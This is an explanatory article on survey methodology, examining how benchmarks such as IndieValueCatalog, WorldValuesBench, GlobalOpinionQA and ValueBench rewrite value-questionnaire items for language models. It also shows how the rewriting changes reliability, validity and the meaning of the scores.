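# How rewriting survey questions as statements changes what value measurements mean

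## What does a value questionnaire measure, and what can rewriting change?

A value questionnaire is a set of survey questions about what people consider important, right or desirable. Sociologists and psychologists have used such questionnaires for decades to compare countries, generations and individuals. More recently, researchers have given them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to see which values the models' answers express or how well the models predict people's answers. They often first rewrite the questions as statements, sentences with a gap, or short stories. The result is a *rewritten instrument*, which often keeps the original questionnaire's name but may no longer measure the same thing.

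Two questionnaires matter most here. The World Values Survey is a series of national interview surveys that began in 1981 and has since reached more than 450,000 people in 120 countries, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. It runs in waves of several years. The seventh lasted from 2017 to 2022 and had 94,728 participants from 64 countries or territories, with 290 questions asked of everyone, according to Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) in *WORLDVALUESBENCH*. An eighth began in January 2024 (World Values Survey, 2025). Respondents rate the importance of family and God, agree or disagree with statements about working mothers, and choose between freedom and equality. They also report how often robberies happen nearby, which isn't strictly a value.

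The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built his Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the basic values in his theory. The original version of the theory had ten, including security, tradition, power and benevolence. Respondents hear short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The European Social Survey has used a version with 21 portraits since 2002. Respondents don't have to rate abstract words such as "security". Schwartz (2021) gives the reason in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*: people can recognise their own values when they compare themselves with someone, even if they have never put those values into abstract terms.

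### The parts of an item

An *item* is one question or statement together with its answer options. The example throughout is question 131 of the World Values Survey (Q131). Its *stem*, the part the interviewer reads out, is "Could you tell me how secure do you feel these days?" The master questionnaire for wave 7 lists four *answer options*: very secure, quite secure, not very secure, not at all secure. The *recorded answer* is a number from 1 to 4, or a negative code if the person doesn't know or won't say.

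For the United States in 2017, for example, IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry from the International Household Survey Network, lists 311 respondents under code 1, 1,380 under code 2, 800 under code 3 and 92 under code 4, plus 13 who gave no answer.

The *score* is what a researcher calculates from those codes, and the same answers can produce different scores. One analyst may report that 65% of those who answered felt very or quite secure. Another may average the codes and get 2.26, where a higher number means less security. Zhao and colleagues rescale the codes of every question to run from 0 to 1, which makes questions with different scales comparable but treats the step from "very" to "quite" as equal to the step from "not very" to "not at all".

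To score the portraits, the German social science institute GESIS recommends reversing the codes so that high means important, averaging the two security portraits, and then subtracting the person's average over all 21 portraits. After the reversal, someone who gives every portrait a 5 has a security score of zero, while someone who gives the security portraits a 5 and averages 4 overall scores plus one. The subtraction corrects for people who rate every portrait as "like me", so the score measures how important security is to someone relative to their other values. A researcher who rewrites only the security portraits and drops the rest can therefore no longer compute the original score.

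### Construct, reliability and validity

The *construct* is the attitude or value that a set of items is meant to measure. Items on the same topic can measure different constructs. Q131 and the first security portrait are both about security, but Q131 is about a feeling, while the portrait describes a person for whom it is important to live in secure surroundings. A note for translators in the GESIS documentation specifies that the portrait refers to surroundings that really are secure, not to the person's feeling of security. A woman in a dangerous district may feel not at all secure and care about security very much. Q150 in the World Values Survey differs from both items. It makes respondents choose between freedom and security, so it shows only which of the two they put first.

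*Reliability* is the share of the variation in answers that is not random error. *Validity* is the degree to which answers reflect the intended construct. Some non-random variation comes from the form of the item rather than the construct, as when some people avoid the ends of any scale. Survey methodologists call this a *method effect*. They can estimate its size with the multitrait-multimethod model, a statistical model for data in which the same people answer questions on several constructs in several formats. In that model, validity refers more narrowly to the share of non-random variation that is due to the construct.

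Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers to a security item have a variance of 100. Random slips and misheard words account for 30. Real differences in how secure people feel account for 56, and the format for the remaining 14. Then

reliability = (56 + 14) / 100 = 0.70

validity = 56 / (56 + 14) = 0.80

Rewriting the item can change its reliability or its validity without changing the other. A new format that everybody handles in a consistent but peculiar way would raise reliability and lower validity, so consistent answers don't settle what an item measures. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), summarizing the testing literature in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, state that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity.

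The original instruments also have flaws, which a rewritten version would share even if it matched the original perfectly. Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.57 for the ten values in the 21-portrait version, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which rises when answers to items for the same value go together. The average is 0.77 for the same ten values in his newest version, which has 57 portraits. The short version's validity is also a problem. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, describe early tests in which the ten values were hard to distinguish statistically. In the German data that GESIS analysed, the estimated correlation between achievement and power was 0.98, so the two scales barely separate what the theory treats as two values.

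### One question in five forms

Here is Q131 next to four rewritten versions. The value statements follow the conversion in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), and the other three versions are illustrations.

| Form | Example | What the respondent does |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | How secure do you feel these days? Very, quite, not very, not at all | Places oneself on a scale |
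| Agree/disagree item | "I feel secure these days." Strongly agree, agree, disagree, strongly disagree | Judges a proposition |
| Value statements | "I feel very secure these days", "I feel quite secure these days", and so on | Picks a sentence |
| Sentence to complete | "These days I feel ___." | Predicts a word |
| Scenario | A better-paid job means walking home at night through streets known for robberies. Take it or turn it down? | Chooses an act |

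The original is an *item-specific question*, meaning that its answer options name degrees of the thing the question is about. The respondent considers how they feel and picks the label that fits.

An *agree/disagree item* adds a step. After consulting the feeling, the respondent must compare it with the one in the statement and express the match as a degree of agreement. Someone who feels quite secure could reasonably choose "agree" (because the feeling is moderate) or "strongly agree" (because the statement is plainly true). Someone who feels *very* secure might disagree with "I feel quite secure these days" because the statement is too weak, and so give the same answer as someone who feels unsafe. Agreement is also open to *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Acquiescence is one kind of *response bias*, which is any tendency to favour one end of a scale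 or one option regardless of content.

A *value statement* combines the question and one of its answers into a self-contained sentence. Of the four rewritten forms, this one stays closest to Q131 because each sentence corresponds to one original option. But the respondent now compares four whole sentences and has to work out their order from the words "very", "quite" and "not", without a numbered scale. These first-person sentences are also a researcher's paraphrases, which no survey respondent ever picked. The 1,380 Americans under code 2, for example, chose "quite secure" in answer to a question.

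Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, turned survey questions into sentences with a gap because the models they studied had been trained to guess hidden words in text. For each question they chose words for each end of the answer scale and looked at how likely the model was to put them in the gap. For Q131 the pair might be "secure" and "insecure". The middle options have no obvious place in this scheme, and a word can be likely simply because it is common in such sentences. Some questions can't be converted to this format, so choosing it also limits which values a study can measure. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024), which reused 237 of these gap sentences, left out two whole categories of the World Values Survey for this reason, economic values and the postmaterialist index (which has respondents rank national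 goals such as order and free speech).

The scenario moves furthest from Q131. A person who turns down the job gives something up for safety, which seems closer to Schwartz's value of security than to the feeling Q131 measures. But the choice also depends on how badly the person needs the money and whether there is a bus. Schwartz's instruments avoid specifying a context because he treats values as holding across situations, and a person's priorities in one situation may differ from those values. Jung and colleagues used a related form, in which the model chooses an action for somebody else. They asked language models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager, and scored each reply by whether the advised action affirmed a given moral value.

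Suppose two people both feel very secure. He never carries much cash and stays in after dark, while she has never thought about the matter. They would give the same answer to Q131 and probably pick the same value statement, but the portrait would separate them, and the scenario most likely would too. The reverse also happens, since a frightened man and a calm one may both turn down the job. Rewriting can therefore change which people count as alike even when the topic stays the same. This is more serious than a shift in percentages, because if a new format only made everyone seem a little more secure, comparisons between people who answered that format would still hold. Researchers use the term *measurement invariance* for the condition that items relate to the construct in the same way in every group, language or format under comparison.

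### Changes in wording, answer options and respondent

Rewriting a survey question for a language model usually makes several changes at once, and it helps to consider them separately. The first is a change in wording, which the World Values Survey has also made itself. Its wave 6 questionnaire (2012) ended the stem of the security question with "in your neighborhood", and wave 7 dropped those words. The American data file for wave 7 still labels the variable "Secure in neighborhood", so a researcher who rewrote the question from its label would restore a limit that the new master questionnaire had removed. The context changed too, because the question followed a block about older people in wave 6 and a block about immigration in wave 7. A model that receives the item alone gets neither block.

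The survey's interviewers must read every question in order and exactly as written, so everyone who hears the English version hears the same quirks of wording. Some research on language models has instead varied the wording. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gave models 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey item and combined the results, because answers sometimes shifted with details as small as the spelling of "organisation" or the capital letter in "God". Averaging makes the result more stable, but it doesn't show that the average measures what the original wording measured.

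Answer options can change while the stem stays word for word the same. In wave 6, respondents could agree, disagree or do neither with the statement that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce; in wave 7 they had five options. Zhao and colleagues kept the questions as ratings, but their version of an importance question labels only the two ends of the scale and uses numbers alone for the steps between. Labels can also affect a model's answers. In *Measuring the Machine*, models favoured "somewhat important" over "moderately important" and tended to avoid "rather important" whatever it meant in context. "Rather important" is the second option in the survey's own questions about family, work and religion. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models the same survey items as closed questions, on an agreement scale and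 as open questions.

The third change is that a language model answers instead of a person. Jung and colleagues changed little else when they gave 17 language models three psychological tests. They kept the original instructions, items and answer options, but added strict directions to reduce refusals. A person who answers Q131 reports on their life in a particular place, but it is unclear what a language model would be reporting if it answered "quite secure." Many studies avoid this problem by changing the task. Jiang and colleagues, for example, show a model 50 to 200 statements that match one real person's survey answers, then have it choose the sentence most likely to fit that person on a new question. This choice can be right or wrong, which a self-report of a feeling ordinarily can't be. It measures how well the model predicts a person's answers and is not evidence that the model holds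 the value in the sentence.

Suppose a researcher has a model choose among the four value statements many times. It picks a "secure" statement 90% of the time, and the researcher compares this with the 65% of Americans who felt secure in 2017. The wording, the answer options and the respondent all differ between the two figures, and any of them could account for the gap. Narrowing down the cause would take at least one more measurement, such as the model's answers to the original question or people's choices among the four statements.

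## How have benchmark builders turned survey questions into statements?

The four value statements for Q131 come from IndieValueCatalog, a dataset that Jiang and colleagues made from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. Researchers use it as a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, to test how well models predict a person's answers. Jiang and colleagues turned 253 questions into statements and replaced each recorded answer with the matching statement, giving about 242 statements for each of 93,279 people. They did the same with 31 questions on topics such as age, schooling and work, which produced statements like "I'm an immigrant to this country".

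The dataset has two versions. The *refined* version has 929 statements, or 3.7 per question on average, and keeps most differences of degree. The *polar* version has 567, or 2.2 per question, and keeps little more than which side a person took.

### The conversion rules

When the answer options are words, the conversion is simple. Benchmark builders drop the request to the respondent ("Could you tell me"), change "you" to "I", and insert each option into the sentence in turn. Anyone with the list of options could then trace a sentence back to its original code.

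Long number scales are harder to turn into statements. In Question 158, people rate their agreement that science and technology are making life healthier, easier and more comfortable, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Jiang and colleagues decided that sentences couldn't express ten degrees precisely, so they mapped the ten points to four statements. These keep the direction and rough strength of an answer, but not the exact number. The description of the mapping doesn't include cut-off points, but some statements must cover more points than others because ten doesn't divide evenly by four.

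The polar version merges statements that fall on the same side of a question. "Agree strongly" and "agree" became "agree", the two kinds of disagreement became "disagree", and "neither agree nor disagree" stayed as a neutral third choice. The reduction varies by topic. The 44 questions on trust and membership of organisations went from 163 statements to 88, or two per question. The six questions of the postmaterialist index have 24 statements in both versions, presumably because a choice among national goals has no sides to merge. Merging also raises the accuracy of random guessing, from 28% with refined statements to 45% with polar ones.

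### Questions 142, 171 and 253

Jiang and colleagues print both versions of a few questions. The sentences for each question follow the same template, so the table gives only the parts that change.

| Question and shared content | Refined version | Polar version |
|---|---|---|
| Q142: losing my job or not finding a job | very much worry; worry a good deal; not much worried; not at all worried | worry; not worried |
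| Q253: my country and individual human rights nowadays | a great deal of respect; fairly much respect; not much respect; no respect at all | respectful; not respectful |
| Q171: attending religious services, apart from weddings and funerals | more than once a week; once a week; once a month; only on special holy days; once a year; less often; never or practically never | often; not often; never or practically never |

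The refined statements for Q142 keep four degrees of worry. The polar version turns "not much worried" into "I'm not worried about losing my job or not finding a job", although someone who gives that answer probably has some worry. Both versions also combine losing a job and not finding one in a single sentence, so they don't show whether the person has a job, which would be useful for predicting their other answers.

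With Q253, merging changes the kind of claim as well as its strength. The refined statements give an amount of respect for human rights, while the polar ones describe the country as either respectful or not. A respondent who sees "not much" respect still sees some, and the polar version removes it. Both versions report conditions in the country rather than a value in the ordinary sense, although the first-person frame ("My country has...") makes them sound like convictions. Two people who care equally about human rights would choose opposite statements if they lived under very different governments.

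The clearest defect is in Q171, where one refined statement is "Apart from weddings and funerals, I attend religious services less often." In the list of options, "less often" follows "once a year", so it clearly means less than once a year. Without that comparison, a reader could take the sentence to describe a person who used to go more. The ambiguity matters because Jiang and colleagues give a model the person's known answers as single sentences, without the options the person didn't choose. The model gets all the alternatives only for the questions it has to predict.

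The polar version of Q171 replaces counts with the word "often". A monthly churchgoer may count as a frequent one in Stockholm and an infrequent one in Lagos, and the printed examples don't show whether once a month counts as "often". The statements also overlap. Someone who never attends services also does "not often" attend them, so two of the three polar statements are true of that person. The model is instructed to choose the statement the person is "most likely to agree with or express", so it could choose one that a lifelong atheist would accept and still be marked wrong.

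Jiang and colleagues handled question 51, about families going without enough food, more carefully. Its polar statements use "often or sometimes" and "rarely or never", so each statement names the answers it combines. Families that rarely lacked food are still grouped with families that never did, but the statement is true of both.

### Reasons for a single format

Jiang and colleagues converted the survey for practical reasons. The original mixes multiple-choice, ranking and rating questions, with scales of different lengths. A model given 200 of one person's answers in that form would have to handle all the formats at once, and training on them would partly teach it to handle formats. When every answer is a sentence, the benchmark needs only one type of task and one measure of accuracy. The researchers also suspected that the survey's fragmented wording and unnatural multiple-choice formats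 could impair a model's understanding, though they present this as a motive for the conversion, not a finding.

The uniform sentences don't remove the effects of the formats in which people originally answered, though. Suppose a woman avoids both ends of every ten-point scale, whatever the topic. Her converted answers will contain many mild statements, and a model that sees only the sentences can't distinguish this method effect from moderate opinions, because the conversion has removed the information needed to detect it.

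Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's questions are static and abstract, that the standardised statements "may oversimplify nuanced expressions of real-world values", and that other ways of processing the data could suit other aims. In describing the conversion, they don't say whether people or a model wrote the 929 sentences, or report any test of whether someone who chose an answer option would choose the sentence made from it. Such a test would probably find few problems with Q131 but might well find some with the attendance question.

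### Benchmarks that keep the question

Some researchers have kept survey questions largely unchanged. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,203 come from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 353 from the World Values Survey. In the basic condition, the model gets each question as originally written, with a letter before each option. Durmus and colleagues compare the probability the model assigns to each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. Because the model and the respondents have the same options, the researchers don't have to decide which statement corresponds to which human answer.

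Even this approach changes the answer options slightly. In the two sample questions that introduce the dataset, "Don't know" is a lettered option like the others, whereas the World Values Survey only gives it a special code. Durmus and colleagues warn that the surveys weren't designed for language models, which limits their validity for that purpose.

For Russian, Chinese and Turkish, Durmus and colleagues had the language model translate the questions, and native speakers on the team checked the results. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, object that such translations can differ from the questions people answered, which could make a model look less accurate than it is. They took 94 questions in the wording used by the survey's interviewers, for 21 combinations of country and language, and had native speakers compare each version with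 the English. For example, the English questionnaire has a statement that children suffer when a mother works for pay, but in the Vietnamese version the statement is that they suffer when she spends too much time working.

Kazemi and colleagues kept such discrepancies because the national results came from those exact questions. They were less strict about the answer options. They required the model to reply with a number and gave it only the range of the scale and the meaning of its two ends.

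WorldValuesBench, by Zhao and colleagues, falls between these approaches and full conversion. It rewords the survey's questions but leaves them as questions. It uses 239 of the first 259, keeping only those that have ordered answers, make sense in any country and don't depend on an earlier question. Zhao and colleagues merged each question's title, explanation and answer options into one sentence that begins with the scale. The question about leisure becomes "On a scale of 1 to 4", followed by the meanings of 1 and 4, and then "how important is leisure time in your life?"

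WorldValuesBench also reordered some answer codes. One question listed its options as "better off", "worse off" and "about the same", which would have made an average of the codes meaningless, so the benchmark moved "about the same" to the middle. WorldValuesBench treated "don't know" and "no answer" as missing data, so it leaves out undecided answers, which have their own option in the GlobalOpinionQA samples.

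WorldValuesBench is also limited to questions whose answers can be put in order. The postmaterialist index isn't among Zhao and colleagues' twelve categories. Jiang and colleagues could include it because a sentence can express a choice among goals without placing that choice on a scale.

### Sentences with a gap

Sentence-completion probes keep even less of a survey question than a numbered scale does, because they leave out the middle options. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* scores each question by taking the log probability of the word for one end of the scale and subtracting the log probability of the word for the other. A positive score means the model assigns a higher probability to the first word.

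Some of the sentences exclude moderate answers. One is "I feel ___ to be a citizen of my country", with the options "proud" and "ashamed". A person who feels neither has no word to choose, and "ashamed" means more than a lack of pride. Another is "Having the army rule is very ___", with the options "good" and "bad". Because "very" applies to either word, both possible answers are extreme. Arora and colleagues tried to make the method more robust by adding synonyms for the two words, but the results were rarely grammatical, and many synonyms were longer than the single word that fits the gap.

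They left economic values out of their experiments, but their appendix gives one sample sentence about them, "I ___ that competition is good", with "agree" and "disagree" as the two choices for the blank. This is an agree/disagree item with the respondent's answer moved into the sentence. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, made 22 refined statements from six economic questions.

To compare a two-answer probe with survey data, researchers have to reduce the human answers to two as well. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* adds each middle option to the nearer end, so that "very important" and "important" become one class. The same merging produced the polar statements. The human figures in such a comparison are therefore no longer the survey's published percentages.

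Arora and colleagues had native speakers of six languages rate 26 machine-translated probes from 1 to 5 for how well they kept the meaning of the English gap sentences. The average was 4.73. They did not do a similar check on the earlier step of turning survey questions into gap sentences, where most of the information disappears.

### Requests for advice

*ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) went further from the original format by turning questionnaire items into requests for advice. The items came from 44 psychological questionnaires covering 453 values and traits. Ren and colleagues made this change partly because they doubted that a model's self-ratings reveal much. Chatbots often refuse to rate themselves ("As an AI, I don't have..."), and users seldom ask them to, but do ask for advice.

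The benchmark's builders first rewrote every item as a first-person statement and marked whether agreement with it counts for or against the value. Items from multiple-choice questions became one statement per option, much as in IndieValueCatalog. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then turned each statement into a yes/no question that a confused person might ask. The instructions required "yes" to mean agreement with the original statement. The tested model replies in up to 50 words, and GPT-4 Turbo rates the reply from 0 for "no" to 10 for "yes". A value's score is the average rating across its items, with ratings reversed for items that count against it.

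The instructions require "yes" to the question to mean the same as agreeing with the statement, but their examples suggest that this is hard to achieve. "I dislike unpredictable situations" becomes "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?", which turns a description of a person into a question about what is right or sensible. Someone who dislikes unpredictable situations might advise a friend not to, and would then agree with the statement but answer "no" to the question. The statement about enjoying life more with a consistent routine becomes "Will establishing a consistent routine enable me to enjoy my life?", which is a request for a prediction.

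One item allows a direct comparison with the gap method, since both projects used a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, who studied national cultures. In the original, people rate how important it is to have sufficient time for their personal or home life. Arora and colleagues turned this into "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", with the gap to be filled by "important" or "unimportant". Ren and colleagues give the advice version as "Should I have sufficient time for my personal or home life?" The gap sentence loses the degrees of importance but is still about importance. The advice question doesn't mention importance at all, and it's hard to imagine a reasonable adviser answering "no".

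These rules also greatly change Schwartz's 40-portrait questionnaire, which ValueBench includes. They turn each portrait into a statement about "I" and then into a request for advice, which removes the comparison with another person. The scoring changes too, because Ren and colleagues average the ratings for each value and don't describe subtracting an overall average, which GESIS recommends.

Ren and colleagues concede that while research on people supports the validity of the original items, their own transformation "may introduce noise and bias". In their main check, human annotators and GPT-4 Turbo agreed in 80% of sampled cases about which of two replies leaned more towards "yes". This supports the scoring of the replies, but if the transformation changed an item's meaning, even well-scored replies would not measure what the original item measured.

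Changing the wording this much also makes exact recall less likely. *Value Portrait* (2025) summarises earlier research suggesting that models' training data probably includes the well-known questionnaires, so models may reproduce memorised patterns when they answer. A light paraphrase may not help much, however, since "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?" differs from its source by one word and a question mark.

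### Scenarios from survey topics

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) keep only the topic of each survey question. They start from ten topics that place countries on two dimensions of the World Values Survey, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated dilemmas set in the family, at work or in legal matters, each with two options that represent opposite ends of a dimension. The researchers then picked 600 by hand for relevance and variety. The tested model chooses A or B, and its score depends on the probabilities it assigns to those two letters.

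In their leading example, the survey question is how important religion is in the respondent's life. In the dilemma, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. This leaves less room for a neutral reply than a direct question does, but it also brings in opinions that the survey question leaves out. A devout Hindu in a mostly Christian company might support elective holidays because of her faith, and an atheist might oppose them because he likes having the same days off as his friends. Her answer would then be scored as if religion were unimportant to her, and his as if it were important to him.

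A rewritten statement usually has an identifiable source sentence, so a reader can compare the two to see what changed. A scenario doesn't, so evidence from respondents matters more. Dang and colleagues had annotators review the test items and also compared 65 Vietnamese respondents' direct survey answers with their choices in matching dilemmas. They found a statistically significant link for six of the ten topics.

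### Who did the rewriting, and what they checked

The table covers the projects described above. "Check of meaning" refers to any reported comparison between the new form and the form it came from.

| Project | Source instrument | New form | Who or what rewrote it | Check of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndieValueCatalog, Jiang and colleagues | World Values Survey, 253 questions | First-person statements | Not stated in the account of the conversion | None in that account |
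| GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues | Pew Global Attitudes and World Values Survey, 2,556 questions | Original questions with lettered options | No rewriting in English; a language model translated | Native speakers checked the translations |
| Kazemi and colleagues | World Values Survey, 94 questions | Original national wording with numerical answers | The researchers changed the answer format | Native speakers compared national wording with the English |
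| WorldValuesBench, Zhao and colleagues | World Values Survey, 239 questions | One-sentence rating questions | The researchers | None reported |
| Gap sentences, Arora and colleagues | Hofstede's questionnaire, 24 questions; World Values Survey, 238 | Sentences with one missing word | The researchers, followed by machine translation | Ratings of 26 translated sentences, not of the step from question to gap |
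| ValueBench, Ren and colleagues | 44 psychological questionnaires | Yes/no requests for advice | The researchers, then GPT-4 Turbo | None reported for the rewriting; a check of the scoring only |
| Scenarios, Dang and colleagues | Ten World Values Survey topics | 600 dilemmas with two options | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with selection by hand | Two people and a model reviewed 300 items; 65 people answered both forms |

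## Does agreeing with a statement measure the same thing as answering a direct question?

The simplest way to use a survey question rewritten as a statement is to ask people whether they agree with it. Researchers have compared these agree/disagree items with item-specific questions since at least the 1960s, with mixed results. Much of the case against statements now rests on experiments in up to 23 European countries, which Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) reported in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*.

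Four people might disagree with the statement "I am generally a happy person" for different reasons. One is generally unhappy. Another is neither happy nor unhappy and mostly feels nothing much. A third is happy 55% of the time and doesn't think that is enough for "generally". The fourth is always happy and finds "generally" too weak. A direct question about how often they are happy, with options from "never" to "always", would separate these people. All four would answer the statement with "disagree", which researchers normally score as less happy.

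The trouble with agree-disagree questions comes from an extra step, in which people compare their own answer with the statement. In *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021) say that people first judge how far their answer is from the statement, then decide whether it is close enough to agree. Someone who thinks medical researchers work pretty hard to protect privacy could therefore agree that they work extremely hard, because the two are close, or disagree, because "pretty hard" falls short.

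The word "strongly" is also ambiguous. Some people take "strongly disagree" to mean that their view is far from the statement, and others that they are sure they disagree. A man who is certain that he is neither happy nor unhappy might strongly disagree that he is happy, and get the same score as someone in despair. Answers become less reliable if people interpret such wording differently from item to item. If each person always interprets it the same way, the answers stay consistent but partly reflect that interpretation, which lowers validity.

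The choice of statement is also arbitrary. A question about health with options from "excellent" to "very bad" could become a statement that one's health is excellent, or good, or fair. People can reject the middle versions because their health is better or because it is worse, so only statements at the ends of the scale avoid this ambiguity. Turning a statement into a direct question involves a similar choice. Dykema and colleagues turn one American survey item, that most government administrators can be trusted to do what is best for the country, into five direct questions. Three ask how well, how much or how often people can trust administrators, and two ask how many administrators they can trust, each with different answer options. Any comparison between a statement and a direct question is therefore a comparison between two particular wordings.

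### A model that separates opinion from format

To measure the effect of format, Saris and colleagues used the multitrait-multimethod model. "Traits" are the opinions under study and "methods" are the formats. The model has two equations:

Y = hT + e

T = vF + mM

Y is the recorded answer. It consists of a stable part, T, and random error, e. The stable part in turn consists of the opinion itself, F, and the person's way of responding to the format, M. The coefficients h, v and m give the strength of each link. When all the variables except the error are standardised, reliability is h², validity is v², and the method effect is m² = 1 − v². Saris and colleagues call the product of reliability and validity the *quality* of an item:

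quality = h² × v²

Quality is the share of all variation in the answers that comes from the opinion. In the earlier invented example about security, it is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56.

The model separates these parts by comparing answers across topics and formats. If answers on different topics correlate more strongly when they share a format, the model treats the excess correlation as an effect of the format. This normally requires every respondent to answer every question in three formats, which is tedious and encourages people to repeat their earlier answers. Saris and colleagues therefore combined the method with a split-ballot experiment. Everyone answered the questions in one format during the main interview of the European Social Survey. About an hour later, random groups answered questions on the same topics, each group in one other format. Groups usually had more than 500 people per country.

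The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- The effects of opinion and format add up, so a person's response habit shifts the answer by the same amount whatever the opinion.
- Response habits are unrelated to the opinions, and habits in one format are unrelated to habits in another.
- Random errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else in the model.
- Each topic has a single underlying opinion, which every format reflects.

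Saris and colleagues cite earlier work in which the additive model did better than a multiplicative one across many data sets. They allowed response habits in different formats to be linked only where the model would not fit otherwise. But they suggest that people may agree with every statement mainly when they have no opinion on the topic. If so, the effect of the format depends on a person's opinion, or on whether they have one, and can't just be added to the effect of the opinion.

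The assumption of a single opinion matters most for rewritten questionnaires. If a new format changes the meaning of just one item, the change mostly looks like random error in this model, but if it changes all the items in the same way, it looks like a method effect. Low validity can therefore mean either that people respond oddly to a format or that they respond sensibly to a different question.

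### Doctors, jobs and immigration

Saris and colleagues ran four experiments in two rounds of the European Social Survey. The table gives the average quality across countries and uses ranges where several items had similar results.

| Topic | Countries | Direct questions | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat patients as equals; doctors discuss treatment | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | "usually" 0.37–0.40; "rarely" 0.18–0.20 |
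| Doctors keep the whole truth from patients | 14 | 0.21 | "usually" 0.48; "rarely" 0.20 |
| Variety, security and risk at work | 10 | 4 options 0.80; 11 options 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Which immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.85–0.89; asked again later 0.76–0.77 | 5 options 0.48–0.51; 7 options 0.44–0.47 |
| Consequences of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 5 options 0.44–0.47; 7 options 0.27–0.35; 11 options 0.21–0.32 |

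In the doctors experiment, everyone first answered how often doctors behave in certain ways, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". One group later agreed or disagreed that doctors "usually" do so, and another that they "rarely" do. For the items about equal treatment and discussing treatment, the direct questions had about twice the quality of the "usually" statements and about four times that of the "rarely" statements. The direct questions had higher quality in all 14 countries. Both reliability and validity were lower for the statements, and validity was especially low for "rarely", at 0.37 and 0.41. Saris and colleagues link the low reliability of the "rarely" items to earlier findings that people make more mistakes when disagreeing with a negative statement.

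The item about keeping the truth from patients performed poorly in every format. The direct question had a reliability of only 0.21, and in Finland its quality was 0.01, compared with 0.60 for the "usually" statement. Saris and colleagues suspect that patients don't know what their doctors hide from them. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the "usually" statement did better, since the people who answered it presumably knew no more.

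The work experiment included a question close to Q131. People first rated how true it was that "My job is secure", from "not at all true" to "very true". Later, one group rated how secure their job was on a four-point scale from "not at all secure" to "very secure", and another group rated it from 0 to 10. Average quality was 0.58 for the statement, 0.80 for the four-point question and 0.82 for the 0-to-10 scale. The gap came from reliability, because validity was at least 0.98 in every format. Saris and colleagues overstate this in their general discussion when they describe validity as considerably better for direct questions in all the experiments.

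The result was the opposite in Belgium, where the work statements had a quality of 0.88 to 0.92 and the direct questions only 0.49 to 0.56. Saris and colleagues note the exception but don't explain it.

In the first immigration experiment, one group answered the same direct question twice, in the main interview and again an hour later. The question's average quality was about 0.87 the first time and 0.76 the second. Its validity at the first asking was exactly 1 in all 23 countries, which looks more like a limit in the fitted model than 23 separate findings. The second asking is therefore fairer to compare with the statements, which another group answered at the same stage. Using it reduces the direct question's advantage over the five-option statements from about 0.37 to 0.26, which is still large.

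The wording also changed along with the format. The direct question was whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no people of a certain group to come and live there. The statement was that it should allow *more* of them. Someone who would admit many immigrants but thinks the country already does might choose "many" and then disagree with "more". Since all three statements contained "more", this person's view of current immigration would affect all three answers, and the model would count that shared influence as a method effect. This may partly explain the statements' low validity, which was between 0.55 and 0.65.

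That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was about as large in the second immigration experiment, where the statements had no "more". For the direct questions, people rated on an 11-point scale whether immigration was bad or good for the economy, whether it undermined or enriched cultural life, and whether it made the country a worse or better place to live. The statements were all negative, for example that immigration is generally bad for the economy. Their quality fell from about 0.45 with five answer options to about 0.27 with eleven. However, the seven- and eleven-point versions had labels only at the ends, so the missing labels may explain part of the drop from five to seven.

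### Correlations that come from the format

A shared format can make unrelated opinions look related. Take the two "usually" statements about doctors, that they treat patients as equals and that they discuss treatment. On average each had a reliability of 0.59. Their validities were 0.68 and 0.62, so the format accounted for 0.32 and 0.38 of their stable variation. If the two opinions were completely unrelated, the answers would still correlate at

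√0.59 × √0.32 × √0.38 × √0.59 ≈ 0.21

For the direct questions, the estimated validity was 1, so the method effect was zero and the expected correlation was 0. In a sample of 500 people, a correlation of 0.21 would almost never arise by chance. A researcher who found it might conclude that people have a general attitude towards doctors, even though the correlation came only from how people use the agreement scale.

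If the opinions are related, the statement format also hides part of the relationship. Suppose the true correlation is 0.50. Random error and the format weaken it to 0.19 in the statements, but the shared format adds 0.21, for a total of 0.40. The direct questions would give 0.37, so the two formats would seem to give similar results. Now suppose the true correlation is −0.50. The direct questions would show −0.37, but the statements would show 0.01, hiding a clear opposition between the two opinions. This matters for measuring values because some values are opposed in Schwartz's theory.

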